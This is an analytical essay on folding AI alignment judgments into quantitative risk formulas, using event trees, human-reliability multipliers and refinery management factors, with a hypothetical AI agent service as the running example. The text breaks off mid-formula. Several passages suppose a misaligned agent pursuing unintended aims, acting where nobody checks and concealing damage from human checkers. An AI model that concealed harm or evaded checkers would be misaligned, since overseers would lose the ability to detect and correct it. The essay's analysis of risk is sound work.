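# Can qualitative alignment judgments be folded into quantitative risk equations?

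## How risk is calculated and where judgment enters

Risk analysis estimates how likely an accident or loss is and how bad it would be. Its quantitative form developed around nuclear reactors and spacecraft. Chemical plants, banks, offshore drillers and, more recently, people who study advanced AI also use versions of it. The basic calculation multiplies the probability of an event by the severity of its consequences. Analysts usually also know things about a system that have no obvious place in that calculation, such as whether managers cut corners or how well operators are trained. For an AI system, the main such factor is alignment, meaning whether the system pursues the aims its developers intend. Assessors normally express their conclusions about alignment, called alignment judgments, in words.

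One way to put a qualitative judgment into a risk equation is to convert it to a number. Suppose a company runs an AI agent service, software that carries out tasks for customers on its own, with access to their accounts and files. Analysts put the chance of a serious incident at 1% a year and the cost at $1 billion, so the expected loss is $10 million a year. This is the base estimate, the figure before anyone adjusts it for judgment. A reviewer then examines the system and rates its alignment "good". The company's table assigns 0.3 to "good", so the analyst multiplies the base estimate by 0.3, and the expected loss falls to $3 million a year. The 0.3 is a modifier, a number based on a judgment that the analyst multiplies by the base estimate or, in other schemes, adds to it.

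In principle, a qualitative judgment can change a risk estimate, because a competent review provides information about how likely harm is. The provisional answer is that a judgment can enter a risk equation if someone converts it into the probability of a defined event, such as the agent doing a particular kind of damage when it has the opportunity. Simply multiplying the risk by a number like 0.3 because of a rating requires evidence that services with that rating have that much less trouble, and such evidence is usually missing.

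### The product and what it hides

A scenario with probability p per year and damage of d dollars has an expected loss of p × d dollars per year. The expected loss from several scenarios is the sum of these products. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a page from an engineering textbook, gives this as an often-used definition of risk, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives it as the traditional one on its *Level 3 PRA Project* page.

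In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) called it misleading to define risk as probability times damage. They broke the question of risk into three: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Answering all three gives a triplet (s, p, x) of a scenario, its probability and its damage, and the risk is the complete list of triplets. Multiplying each p by its x and adding up the results loses most of the information in that list.

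For the agent service, very different risks can have the same expected loss. Annual chances of 1% of losing $1 billion, 50% of losing $20 million, and one in 100,000 of losing $1 trillion each give an expected loss of $10 million a year. A company with $200 million in the bank can pay out $20 million every other year and carry on. A $1 billion incident would bankrupt it, and a $1 trillion loss would fall almost entirely on other people. Expected loss is a fair guide for someone who faces many separate risks and can absorb any one of them, because good and bad years even out. After a rare and very large loss, there may be no later years to offset it.

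Kaplan and Garrick proposed representing risk as a curve that gives, for each level of damage, the probability of at least that much. Because analysts are also unsure where the curve lies, Kaplan and Garrick preferred a family of curves. Sixteen years later, in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, Kaplan (1997) still maintained that risk "is not a number". The NRC now takes a similar view. Its *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* says that the results "can't be reduced to a single number", and its analysts now add a fourth question to the original three, about how confident they are in the answers.

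Expected loss is still useful for comparing options, but it hides whether a modifier lowers the probability of an incident or its severity. The reviewer's $3 million could mean a 0.3% chance of losing $1 billion, if good alignment makes incidents less likely, or a 1% chance of losing $300 million, if it makes them less severe.

### Event sequences

No one has records long enough to estimate the probability of a rare accident by counting past cases. Analysts instead use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), in which they break the accident into a sequence of events, each common or simple enough to estimate, and assign each a probability. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first large-scale use of it to estimate the chance of catastrophe in a complex engineered system.

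Cross and Youngblood (2018), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Procedures Guide for Offshore Applications*, work through a small case. Something upsets a facility 0.1 times per unit of time; call the unit a year. System A should deal with it, and fails with probability 0.02. If A fails, systems B and C can do the job together, and each fails with probability 0.03. If B works and C doesn't, the crew can still limit the damage, and fails to do so with probability 0.05. The frequency of the path on which A fails, B works, C fails and the crew succeeds is then

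0.1 × 0.02 × 0.97 × 0.03 × 0.95 = 0.0000553,

or about once in 18,000 years.

Every factor after the first is a conditional probability, the chance of one event given that others have happened. The 0.03 for system C is its chance of failing given that the upset has occurred, A has failed and B has worked. This is easy to get wrong. If A and C share a power supply, A's failure suggests the power may be out, and C's chance of failing might be 0.5 instead of 0.03. That would make the path about seventeen times as frequent, even though neither system is less reliable on an ordinary day.

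In the same small tree, a favorable judgment about the crew can lower the frequency of the worst outcome only slightly. That outcome happens in two ways. Either A and B both fail, in which case nothing the crew does makes a difference (0.1 × 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.00006 a year), or A fails, B works, and both C and the crew fail (about 0.000003 a year). Even if the crew never failed, the frequency of the worst outcome would drop by less than 5%. An analyst who multiplied the total by 0.3 because an inspector found the crew excellent would be claiming a 70% cut that the facility's design rules out. The inspector's judgment belongs in the crew's failure probability of 0.05, where it affects only the second path.

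### Judgment inside the base estimate

The base estimate in a risk calculation depends on judgment, as does the reviewer's rating of "good". The best evidence for this comes from a European benchmark exercise called ASSURANCE, in which seven teams analysed the same ammonia storage plant from the same documents. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) compared the results in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*. Among the six teams that gave numerical frequencies, the highest estimate for a rupture at the arm that unloads ammonia from trucks was 14,000 times the lowest. The estimates ranged from roughly once in 500 years to once in nearly seven million years.

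The groups were experienced, and the coordinators could identify the sources of most of the spread. For a break in the main feeding pipe, one team had counted 10 metres of pipe and another 1,000. Some teams included damage from outside impacts and others didn't. They took failure rates from different databases, or different rates from the same database. The six teams largely agreed on which accidents were the most and least likely, so their rankings were much more consistent than their magnitudes, which is a concern for anyone planning to multiply the magnitudes by another factor.

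The choice of scenarios is also a judgment, since no list is ever complete. Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding a category, "other", for everything the analysts had failed to think of, and estimating its probability from the fact that none of it had happened yet. Choosing data takes judgment too. When a plant has too little history of its own, analysts borrow data from plants that they "deem" similar (Kaplan and Garrick's word). When there is no data to borrow, they rely on experts. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on risk assessment in public debate, points out that the engineers who worried about the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to go on, and that risk managers routinely have to derive probabilities from experts' qualitative assessments.

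Kaplan would not have accepted that this makes probability a matter of opinion. He held that a probability is the degree of confidence that the evidence dictates, so two people with the same evidence must arrive at the same number. The ammonia teams had the same documents but arrived at different numbers. Kaplan's defenders can fairly reply that the teams brought different experience, so their total evidence differed. But that is true of all real analysts, so his ideal is of little use to a company that has hired only one team.

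The 1% for the agent service is probably less reliable than any figure in the ammonia study. Such services have a short history. Someone had to decide what counts as a serious incident, which other services are comparable and whose guess to trust. Jackson and colleagues add that classical PRA assumes analysts can specify in advance how a system will fail, a poor assumption for general-purpose AI working in open-ended settings.

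Risk equations already depend on judgment, so an alignment judgment can't be excluded just for being subjective. A stronger objection is that converting a rating of "good" into 0.3 gives critics nothing to examine. The ASSURANCE coordinators could explain a large disagreement between teams because each team had used a pipe length and a failure rate that others could check and dispute. If one company's table converts "good" into 0.3 and another's converts it into 0.6, there are no comparable inputs to check.

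### The system, the organization and the analysis

Assessors who say they have adjusted an estimate for judgment may have judged quite different things. The reviewer of the agent service judged the system itself, and concluded from logs of the agent's work and test results that it does what its developers intend. If correct, that conclusion is relevant to the agent's propensity, meaning how readily it does a harmful thing it is able to do. It is almost irrelevant to whether a thief with a customer's password could misuse the agent.

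Before the *Challenger* launch in January 1986, the engineer Roger Boisjoly and several colleagues warned against it, and *Big Bang, Low Bar* describes NASA's response as disdainful. An assessor who knew how the agency treated warnings would have had good reason to raise the estimated risk, even with the same rocket and engineering data. Such a judgment about an organization changes the estimated chance that staff will report faults, make repairs and stop in time when something looks wrong, so it can affect many branches of an event tree at once.

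A judgment about the quality of the analysis works differently again, because it concerns the estimate and leaves the plant or the agent alone. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, gave it an exact form. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument behind the estimate is sound. A published estimate is really P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. What a decision-maker needs is

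P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

In an example from Ord and colleagues, a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the report's argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is. The overall chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues thought even a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw was optimistic, given how often journals retract papers.

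A one-in-a-thousand doubt about the analysis hardly matters for an estimate as high as 1%, but larger doubts do matter. If there is a 10% chance that the analysis of the agent service is unsound, and the yearly chance of an incident in that case is 5%, the overall figure is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.4%, and the expected loss rises to $14 million. Under this formula, a flawless analysis leaves the estimate unchanged rather than lowering it. Doubt moves the estimate towards what the risk would be if the analysis were wrong, which is almost always higher when the estimate is very low.

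Companies that combine all of these judgments into one grade for "safety" or "confidence" can no longer use any of them. When a well-aligned agent is run by a careless company and described in a thin analysis, an analyst needs to lower some terms and raise others, but can't tell which from an overall grade of "fair".

### What would make 0.3 right

The reviewer's "good" is a judgment about the system, so suppose that it is a sound one and take the multiplication at face value. If incidents cost the same $1 billion whenever they come, then the $3 million is correct when

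P(incident | rated "good") = 0.3 × P(incident),

with both probabilities covering the same period, the same kind of incident and the same kind of service. In words: services with this rating have serious incidents at a rate of 0.3% a year, where the services behind the base estimate have them at 1%. This is a factual claim, and with enough services and enough years someone could check it by counting.

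It depends on where the 1% came from. If the analysts got it by studying services that had all passed a similar review, then "good" was part of the estimate from the start and the right modifier is 1. It also depends on the word. In the ASSURANCE project a "likely event" meant different things to different teams, and if the next reviewer would have called the same agent "acceptable", the company's figure depends partly on whom it hired. (What a rating can mean as a number at all is a separate problem.)

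Whether 0.3 is the right multiplier for a "good" alignment rating also depends on how much of the base estimate comes from misalignment. Suppose that 0.6 percentage points of the 1% come from the agent pursuing aims nobody gave it, and the other 0.4 from stolen passwords and ordinary software faults. Even perfect alignment would leave a yearly chance of 0.4%, or $4 million, so no alignment rating could justify $3 million. For 0.3 to be right, at least 70% of the base estimate has to come from misalignment, and at exactly 70% the agent would have to be perfectly aligned, which is more than the reviewer claimed. If the share is 90%, "good" has to mean that misalignment causes incidents a bit more than a fifth as often as the base estimate assumed. A table with one number per rating doesn't include this share, so the company would have multiplied by 0.3 whether it was 90% or 10%.

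## Multiplying, adding and capping human-error factors

In the offshore example, the crew failed to limit the damage with probability 0.05, and that number was the right place to account for an inspector's good opinion of the crew. Human reliability analysis is the branch of risk analysis that estimates such probabilities. Its practitioners, most of whom work on nuclear plants, have converted judgments about conditions into multipliers since at least the early 1980s. Their formulas are the obvious place to look for a sound way to use the agent reviewer's 0.3.

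In most of the methods, an analyst first picks a task, such as diagnosing a fault from control-room instruments, and looks up its nominal human error probability, the chance that a person fails at that kind of task under ordinary conditions. The analyst then judges the actual conditions, such as stress, training or the layout of the controls, and adjusts the nominal figure for each. These conditions are called performance shaping factors, and every method has its own list. Baweja, Coles and colleagues (2023), in *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors*, compared how the main methods combine their factors and asked eight of the people behind the methods why they combine them that way.

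### Multiplying

The plainest formula is that of SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk Human Reliability Analysis), which Gertman and colleagues published for the NRC in 2005. The analyst classes a task as diagnosis, with a nominal probability of 0.01, or as action, with 0.001. The analyst then rates eight factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, ergonomics, fitness for duty and work processes. Each rating has a multiplier, and the adjusted probability is

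P = P₀ × F₁ × F₂ × … × F₈,

where P₀ is the nominal probability and F₁ to F₈ are the eight multipliers. A multiplier of 1 leaves the estimate alone. Adverse conditions have multipliers above 1 and favorable ones have multipliers below 1.

A product like this can exceed 1, which no probability can. When three or more factors are adverse, SPAR-H analysts therefore use

P = P₀F / (P₀(F − 1) + 1),

where F is the product of all eight multipliers. The correction looks arbitrary but has a simple meaning. Express the probability as odds, the chance of failure divided by the chance of success, and the formula just multiplies the nominal odds by F. Odds can grow without limit while the probability only gets closer to 1. A conference paper on the method, *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method*, presents the correction as a way to reduce double counting of influences that several factors share,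 although nothing in the formula measures how much they share.

In 1986 Williams proposed HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, which asks the analyst for a second judgment. The analyst chooses one of nine generic task types, each with a nominal probability, and goes through 38 error-producing conditions. Each condition has a maximum multiplier, from 1.02 up to 17 for an unfamiliar situation. Few conditions apply at full strength, so the analyst also judges a proportion between 0 and 1. The effect of one condition is

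E = (M − 1) × A + 1,

where M is the maximum multiplier and A is the judged proportion. The adjusted probability is the nominal one times the effects of all the conditions that apply:

P = P₀ × E₁ × E₂ × … × Eₙ.

If the analyst sets the proportion for unfamiliarity at 0.3, its effect is 16 × 0.3 + 1 = 5.8, and a nominal probability of 0.01 becomes 0.058.

Baweja and colleagues describe the proportion as roughly the likelihood that the condition is present at all, though it could also mean how strongly the condition applies. The arithmetic is the same either way, since a 30% chance of a factor of 17 and a 70% chance of a factor of 1 average 5.8. HEART analysts at least record a condition's maximum effect separately from how far it applies in the case at hand, whereas the agent company's table combines the two.

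### A line on a log scale

SLIM, the Success Likelihood Index Methodology, dates from 1984 and has no table of multipliers. Embrey and colleagues designed it for a panel of experts, who rate a set of tasks on each factor and decide how important each factor is. The index for a task is

SLI = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ,

where R₁ is the task's rating on the first factor, W₁ is that factor's importance, and the importance weights sum to 1. The index is only a score. To get an error probability P from it, analysts use

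log P = a × SLI + b,

and work out the constants a and b from at least two tasks whose error probabilities they already know.

Suppose that high ratings mean good conditions. One known task scores 8 and people fail at it once in 1,000 tries; another scores 2 and people fail at it once in 10. With logarithms to base 10, the line through these two points has a = −1/3 and b = −1/3. A new task that scores 5 then has log P = −2, so its error probability is 0.01. This estimate depends as much on the known tasks as on the panel's ratings. If people failed at the worse task once in 100 tries instead, the same ratings would give the new task an error probability of about 0.003.

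Baweja and colleagues class SLIM as an additive method, unlike most of the others, which multiply. This is true of the index but not of the probability. Adding to the logarithm of a probability multiplies the probability, so in the example every three-point drop in the index makes an error ten times as likely, whatever the starting index. The line itself also doesn't keep the probability below 1.

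### Adding the excesses

The NRC's own newer method, set out in the NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* of 2022, mostly adds. Its analysts consider up to five ways of failing at a task, such as missing a signal or misunderstanding it. For each one they calculate

P = P_B × [1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + … + (wₙ − 1)] / Re.

Here w₁ is the weight of the first factor, which is people's observed error rate under the adverse condition divided by their error rate without it. Subtracting 1 leaves the excess error caused by the condition. Seventeen factors can have weights. Re is a recovery factor that accounts for the chance that someone notices the error and corrects it in time. It is 1 unless the analyst justifies a higher value.

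P_B is the base probability for that way of failing. It comes from three factors that the NRC treats as relevant to every task: how familiar the scenario is, how complex the task is, and whether the necessary information is available and reliable. Each has its own error probability (P_F, P_C and P_I), and

P_B = 1 − (1 − P_F)(1 − P_C)(1 − P_I).

This is the chance that at least one of the three leads to a failure, if they act independently. Analysts use the same rule to combine the ways of failing, then the separate tasks within an action, and finally to include the chance that the crew runs out of time.

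The recovery factor is the part of the method closest to the agent reviewer's reassurance, because it lets an analyst lower an estimate by judgment. The NRC gives no reference values for it. Before taking any credit for recovery, the analyst has to show that something would alert the crew to the error, that someone is responsible for watching for it, and that enough time would remain to correct it. The base figures already reflect crews who check their own and each other's work, so an analyst who credits recovery carelessly would count that checking twice. The NRC warns that the factor should not be "just a number that is applied generically to reduce the HEP" (the human error probability), which is how a table that assigns 0.3 to every "good" would use it.

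### One operator, three estimates

An operator under extreme stress has barely enough time to diagnose a fault in a highly complex situation. The nominal error probability is 0.01. Jamshidi and Sadeghi's *Neural Network Based Human Reliability Analysis Method in Production Systems* (2021) gives SPAR-H's multiplier for barely adequate time as 10, and their *Application of Accelerated Life Testing in Human Reliability Analysis* (2021) gives 5 for extreme stress and 5 for high complexity.

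Plain multiplication gives 0.01 × 5 × 5 × 10 = 2.5. SPAR-H's correction gives 2.5 / (0.01 × 249 + 1) = 0.72. Adding each multiplier's excess over 1 gives 0.01 × (1 + 4 + 4 + 9) = 0.18. An IDHEAS-ECA analyst would use different weights, but using the same numbers isolates the effect of the combining rule.

| Conditions so far | Multiplying the probability | Multiplying the odds | Adding the excesses |
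|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Extreme stress (5) | 0.05 | 0.048 | 0.05 |
| Plus high complexity (5) | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Plus barely adequate time (10) | 2.5 | 0.72 | 0.18 |

The three forms give nearly the same result when there is only one factor. With three factors, one form gives an impossible probability, another gives a 0.72 probability that the operator fails, and the third gives 0.18, even though the analyst made the same three judgments each time. In an event tree, every accident path that includes this failure would be four times as frequent under the second form as under the third.

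Adding can also produce probabilities above 1, which are impossible. With a nominal probability of 0.1, the same three factors give 1.8. Baweja and colleagues tested deliberately severe cases, combining the three heaviest weights in IDHEAS-ECA with a wide range of base probabilities, for a total of 3,671 combinations for each way of failing. For failures of understanding, 86% of the results were above 1 and the highest was 48, but for failures of coordination between teams, only 2% were above 1. They recommended passing the results through an S-shaped curve, which keeps them in the same order and below 1.

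The crudest remedy is to cap the result at 1, as the guidance for CREAM, a method from the late 1990s, tells analysts to do. Results of 1.1 and 48 then become the same estimate, and the analyst can no longer tell which situation is worse.

SPAR-H's correction preserves the order among the cases it applies to, but it applies only from the third adverse factor, which can make the estimate fall when conditions get worse. For an operator with barely adequate time (multiplier 10) and poor ergonomics (10), the estimate is 0.01 × 100 = 1, or certain failure. Adding high stress (2) makes three adverse factors, so the analyst switches to the corrected formula, and the estimate falls to 2 / 2.99 = 0.67.

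Developers told Baweja and colleagues that they weren't much troubled by results above 1. They took such a result to mean that a situation was bad and someone should fix it. That is reasonable for engineers redesigning a control room, who mainly need to know which conditions do the most harm, but it doesn't help an analyst who has to multiply the result by a loss in dollars.

### What each form assumes

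Each rule is a claim about how conditions act together. Suppose harm occurs only if an operator misreads a gauge and then misses the mistake on a second look. Each happens with probability 0.1, so both happen with probability 0.01. A cluttered display makes the misreading five times as likely, and haste makes the operator five times as likely to miss it. Under both conditions, the combined probability is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, 25 times the original. The factors multiply because they affect different steps, both of which must go wrong for harm to occur.

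Suppose instead that the 0.01 consists of two kinds of failure, misreading the gauge and pressing the wrong button, and that clutter affects only the first and haste only the second. If either condition alone would raise the total to 0.05, each adds 0.04, and together they raise it to 0.09. The increases add because clutter raises the error probability by the same amount whether or not the operator is in a hurry. Both patterns could easily occur in the same plant, even in the same task.

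Multiplication also assumes that a condition has the same proportional effect whatever the starting probability, which can't hold when that probability is high. If the operator already misreads the gauge half the time, no condition can make misreading ten times as common. Multiplying the odds instead, which statisticians call a logistic form, gives nearly the same result while errors are rare, and the probability levels off as they become common. This keeps the assumption that each condition scales the others but prevents probabilities above 1.

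Baweja and colleagues instead say that independent factors should be added and interdependent ones may need to be multiplied. This confuses two kinds of dependence. Stress and time pressure may tend to occur together, or stress may do more damage when time is short. Only the second kind matters for choosing between adding and multiplying.

The evidence leans slightly towards adding. The studies that Baweja and colleagues cite include work on combined stresses, from Broadbent's 1963 experiments to Hancock and Pierce's 1985 review of heat and noise. The results were somewhat mixed, but the effects generally added, and combinations very rarely did more harm than the sum of the separate effects. Mount and colleagues (1999) found no interaction between ability and conscientiousness in predicting job performance in either of two studies. In a 2018 meta-analysis, Van Iddekinge and colleagues found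 that the effects of ability and motivation also mostly add.

However, a score for job performance is very different from a probability of error, and many of the studies covered only one or two factors. Small effects also make it hard to tell whether factors multiply or add. Two factors of 1.5 give 2.25 if they multiply and 2 if they add. With a nominal error probability of 0.01, a researcher would need tens of thousands of trials to tell the resulting error rates of 2.25% and 2% apart. The NRC has sorted its collected data on human error into 27 tables, one of which covers the combined effects of multiple factors.

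Multiplication has even less support. Most of the developers Baweja and colleagues interviewed said they multiplied because their predecessors had, a habit that goes back to a 1983 handbook. Some also liked that it gives higher and therefore more cautious estimates. The interviewee for HEART said there was no evidence that conditions do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects. But HEART analysts multiply, and multiplying two factors above 1 always gives more than that sum. The interviewee for NARA, a nuclear version of HEART with the same arithmetic, had seen data in which the combined effect did exceed the sum.

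The NRC drew a firm conclusion. Araguas (2024), in *Research Information Letter (RIL) 2024-04*, the memo that circulated the review inside the agency, dismissed the older formulas as "a legacy practice" without a sound technical basis and said that "a few meta studies and data analyses" supported the agency's own. Baweja and colleagues were more cautious. They wrote that the question had no definitive answer and that a multiplicative form might be appropriate, and they suggested experiments on three factors at a time.

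### Credit for good conditions

The agent reviewer's 0.3 is below 1, and human reliability analysts have found factors below 1 much harder to justify than factors above 1. SPAR-H includes some: analysts divide the error probability by 10 if an operator has more than five times the time required, and by 100 if the operator has more than fifty times. HEART and NARA have none. NARA's developers spent a couple of years trying to include favorable conditions and found no consistent benefit. One of them told Baweja and colleagues that they called this the "John Wayne effect", because an analyst can't count on John Wayne being on shift. In IDHEAS-ECA, a good condition can cancel a bad one and return its weight to 1, but no weight goes below 1.

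Several developers said that an analyst has to know what the baseline is before crediting anyone with performing better than it. The agent company has this problem too, because its 0.3 depends on how well aligned the services that the 1% came from were.

The combining rule also matters for favorable factors. Two factors of 0.3 multiply to 0.09. Adding their excesses gives a combined factor of 1 − 0.7 − 0.7 = −0.4, and therefore a negative probability, so the additive form is safe only for adverse conditions. When one factor is favorable and the other adverse, multiplication gives a lower estimate than addition, even though developers like multiplication for its caution.

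Suppose the reviewer rates the agent's alignment "good" (0.3) and its password controls "poor" (10). Multiplying the factors raises the 1% base estimate to 3%, for an expected loss of $30 million a year. Adding each factor's difference from 1 instead gives a combined factor of 1 − 0.7 + 9 = 9.3, for an expected loss of $93 million a year. Adding is more accurate here because misalignment and password theft cause largely separate incidents. Multiplying would cut the estimated losses from weak passwords by 70% because the agent's alignment was rated good.

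### Error and intent

These methods were all built for people trying to do the task. A developer who worked on two of them told Baweja and colleagues that the baseline is an operator who correctly follows the procedures. The methods then use stress, clutter and haste to explain why someone with the right aim falls short, whereas an alignment judgment is about whether the aim is right.

The same condition can therefore push the risk in opposite directions. More time, clearer information and better tools make a willing operator less likely to cause harm, but they make harm more likely from an agent pursuing something its developers never intended, because they help it succeed. For such an agent, SPAR-H's factor of 0.1 for ample time would be wrong in direction as well as in size. An analyst who doesn't know which kind of agent is running the service can't look up the right multiplier for time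 in any of these tables.

Recovery from errors also works differently. A tired operator makes mistakes wherever the task is hard, leaves the evidence in plain view and usually welcomes a colleague's correction. A system with other aims might do its damage where nobody is checking, or conceal it. The credit given for a second checker is based on how well one catches honest mistakes, and a checker may be much less effective against such a system.

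The studies of conscientiousness and motivation come closest to measuring intent, but they compared more and less diligent workers in jobs they had agreed to do. Few if any of these workers can have been working against their employer. Within that range, low motivation merely added to the effect of low ability, but an analyst can infer little from this about a capable system with the wrong goal.

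Researchers now designing AI agents for nuclear control rooms still use these factors to assess the human operator. *NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI assistant that uses the IDHEAS-ECA factors to estimate an operator's error probability as the work proceeds. If the risk passes a threshold, the assistant can't act without human approval. Xiao and colleagues, who tested the assistant on a simulator, tie its suggestions to a map of the written procedures to guard against invented steps. They have no factor for what the assistant is trying to do.

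One older method, the cause-based decision tree method of 1992, includes intent. It lists eight mechanisms through which an operator can fail, and one is deliberate violation. Its developers seem to have had in mind a crew that departs from its instructions, not sabotage, since they listed deliberate violation among problems between operators and procedures. Deliberate violation has its own set of questions and its own probability, which the analyst adds to the probabilities of the other seven mechanisms instead of using it to multiply the chance of a slip.

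## Management scores as multipliers of failure rates

A performance shaping factor applies to one person doing one task, but managers affect many tasks and machines at once. They set the maintenance budget, decide who gets trained, and act on or ignore reports of trouble. Some analysts therefore score a whole site's management and multiply every failure rate there by a single number, the management factor. This is the established method closest to what the agent company did with its rating of "good".

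The clearest example still in use is in Recommended Practice 581 of the American Petroleum Institute (API), a standard for planning inspections of pressure vessels, pipes and tanks at refineries and chemical plants. Cenosco's *Exploring API 581* (2025), a software vendor's guide to the calculation, explains its most common formula for the probability that a piece of equipment leaks or ruptures:

P(t) = G × D(t) × M.

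G is the generic failure frequency, which comes from industry records for that type of equipment. D(t) is the damage factor, which adjusts for the corrosion, cracking and other damage that this item may have suffered by time t. M is the management systems factor. The analyst multiplies P(t) by the consequences of a leak to get the risk.

### From an audit to a factor

M comes from an audit. ReliaSoft's *Defining the Management Score*, a help page for another vendor's software, describes 101 questions worth 1,000 points in total, on plant management, operations, maintenance, safety, inspection, training and engineering. If s is the score as a percentage of those points, then

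M = 10^(1 − 0.02s).

A score of 0% gives a factor of 10, 50% gives 1, and 100% gives 0.1. Each additional ten percentage points cuts every failure frequency on the site by 37%, regardless of which questions the points came from. If a site loses 100 points on maintenance and gains 100 on training, the factor applied to its pipe corrosion failures stays the same. The agent company's factor of 0.3 would require a score of 76%.

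SLIM analysts also use a line on a log scale, but they fit it to tasks with known error probabilities, while API uses the same two constants for every site.

Generic frequencies are averages over many plants, so if they are accurate, the factors for all those plants should average 1. The formula's constants also don't ensure this. If half the plants score 25% and half score 75%, the average score is 50%, but the factors are 3.16 and 0.32, which average 1.74. The formula would then predict 74% more leaks across the industry than were recorded.

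An analyst who can't arrange an audit can set ReliaSoft's software to use a score of 500 points, which makes the factor 1. Managers who expect to score below 500 therefore get a lower risk estimate by skipping the audit.

### Where the hundredfold range came from

API started the project behind the standard in 1993, with 23 oil and chemical companies as sponsors. Kaley (2016) writes in *Examining the Latest Changes to API RP 581 Risk-Based Inspection Methodology* that they wanted methods that inspectors could use, without being experts in probability, to adjust generic failure rates by "modification factors". DNV's *3rd edition of the API RP 581 RBI standard* adds that the original intention was a workbook for easy hand calculation. A single multiplier for a whole refinery suits that purpose well.

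The underlying technology came from DNV, a risk-management company, as Kaley recounts in *Sunsetting API RP 581 Risk-Based Inspection Semi-Quantitative Methodology* (2025). DNV's consultants already had a management audit called MANAGER, which produced a factor of 1 for an average plant, 0.1 for a completely good one and 100 for a completely bad one. API's scale has the same midpoint and lower end, so it may be a shortened version of MANAGER's.

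MANAGER's designers gave their factor a range of three orders of magnitude for two reasons, which Williams and Hurst (1992) explain in *A Comparative Study of the Management Effectiveness*. Failure frequencies for many components appeared to vary by a factor of 1,000, and a review of pipe and vessel failures had found that better safety management might have prevented or safely contained more than 80% of them.

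Neither fact justifies the range. Failure frequencies vary for many reasons besides management, including materials, operating conditions and how people count failures. In the ammonia study, estimates for one part of one plant differed by a factor of 14,000, even though the management was the same for every team. If perfect management prevents 80% of failures, 20% still happen, so the best factor is 0.2. A factor of 0.1 would require management to prevent 90%. The 80% figure also doesn't show how much worse than average a badly managed plant can be.

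MANAGER's assessors used only a small part of their scale. Williams and Hurst report that about 50 audits produced factors between 0.5 and 8, a sixteenfold range. None of the audited sites was rated good enough for a factor as low as 0.3.

### What a site-wide factor changes

Suppose a refinery has a badly corroded vessel and a pipe in better condition. At an average audit score, the leak frequency is 0.0015 a year for the vessel and 0.00015 a year for the pipe. A leak would cost $10 million at the vessel and $40 million at the pipe. Their expected annual losses depend on the site's audit score as follows.

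| | Score 20% (factor 3.98) | Score 50% (factor 1) | Score 80% (factor 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vessel | $59,700 | $15,000 | $3,800 |
| Pipe | $23,900 | $6,000 | $1,500 |
| Total | $83,600 | $21,000 | $5,300 |

The total risk changes sixteenfold between the lowest and highest of these scores, but the vessel's risk is always 2.5 times the pipe's. Multiplying every item's risk by the same number can't change their order, so the factor is irrelevant to much of what inspectors need. API's *Risk-Based Inspection Methodology* (2016) notes that in most plants a small share of the equipment carries a large share of the risk, and that inspectors can manage the total by concentrating on those items. They could identify the same items without auditing the management.

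The factor does affect when inspections happen. In Cenosco's account, the analyst sets a target level of risk and increases the equipment's age in the calculation until the risk exceeds the target. At a factor of 0.25, the damage factor can grow four times as large as it could at an average site before an inspection is due. If the auditors were too generous, inspections across the whole site will be late. An error in the management factor affects every item in the same direction, whereas errors in estimates for separate pipes tend to partly cancel out in the total.

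Comparisons between sites, or between units with different factors, can change too. Cenosco's *RBI 581 Overview* says the company's software lets users set the factor separately for each unit. If the pipe belonged to a unit that scored 20% and the vessel to one that scored 80%, the pipe would have about six times the vessel's risk. Inspecting the pipe first would then make sense only if the audit scores justify such large factors.

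### Following management into particular failures

Other methods are meant to identify which failures bad management causes. PRIMA, the Process Risk Management Audit, grew out of British work related to MANAGER. Its developers sorted past failures of pipes and vessels by their causes and by the checks that could have caught them, then gave more weight to the areas of management that had caused more of them. These weights have a clearer basis than a general list of good practices, but the audit still produces one multiplier for the site.

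In 1994 Davoudian, Wu and Apostolakis proposed the Work Process Analysis Model (WPAM) for nuclear plants. An analyst divides a process such as maintenance into steps, from setting priorities to returning equipment to service, and considers how the organization affects each one. The model is mainly useful for finding failures that are likely to occur together. For example, if one department plans repairs badly, two pumps that look independent because they have different designs and sit in separate rooms may both be out of order when the plant needs them. The analyst can then raise the probability that the second pump fails given that the first has failed.

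The SAM (System-Action-Management) framework, which Murphy and Paté-Cornell published in 1996, connects management to accidents through people's decisions and actions. If m is a management policy and a₁, a₂ and so on are the actions people might take, then

P(accident | m) = P(accident | a₁) P(a₁ | m) + P(accident | a₂) P(a₂ | m) + …

Suppose that technicians usually skip a safety test 10% of the time, but skip it 30% of the time under a policy that rewards speed. Suppose also that the accident probability is 0.01 if they skip the test and 0.001 if they do it. The policy then raises the overall probability from 0.0019 to 0.0037. It triples the number of skipped tests but only about doubles the risk, because some accidents happen even when technicians do the test. The analyst calculates this factor of about two instead of assigning it to the policy in advance.

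BORA (Barrier and Operational Risk Analysis), a 2006 method by Aven, Sklet and Vinnem for oil and gas leaks offshore, works on barriers, the safeguards that stop an error from turning into an accident. For each barrier, the analyst starts from an industry-average probability of failure and calculates

P_revised = P_average × (w₁Q₁ + w₂Q₂ + … + wₙQₙ).

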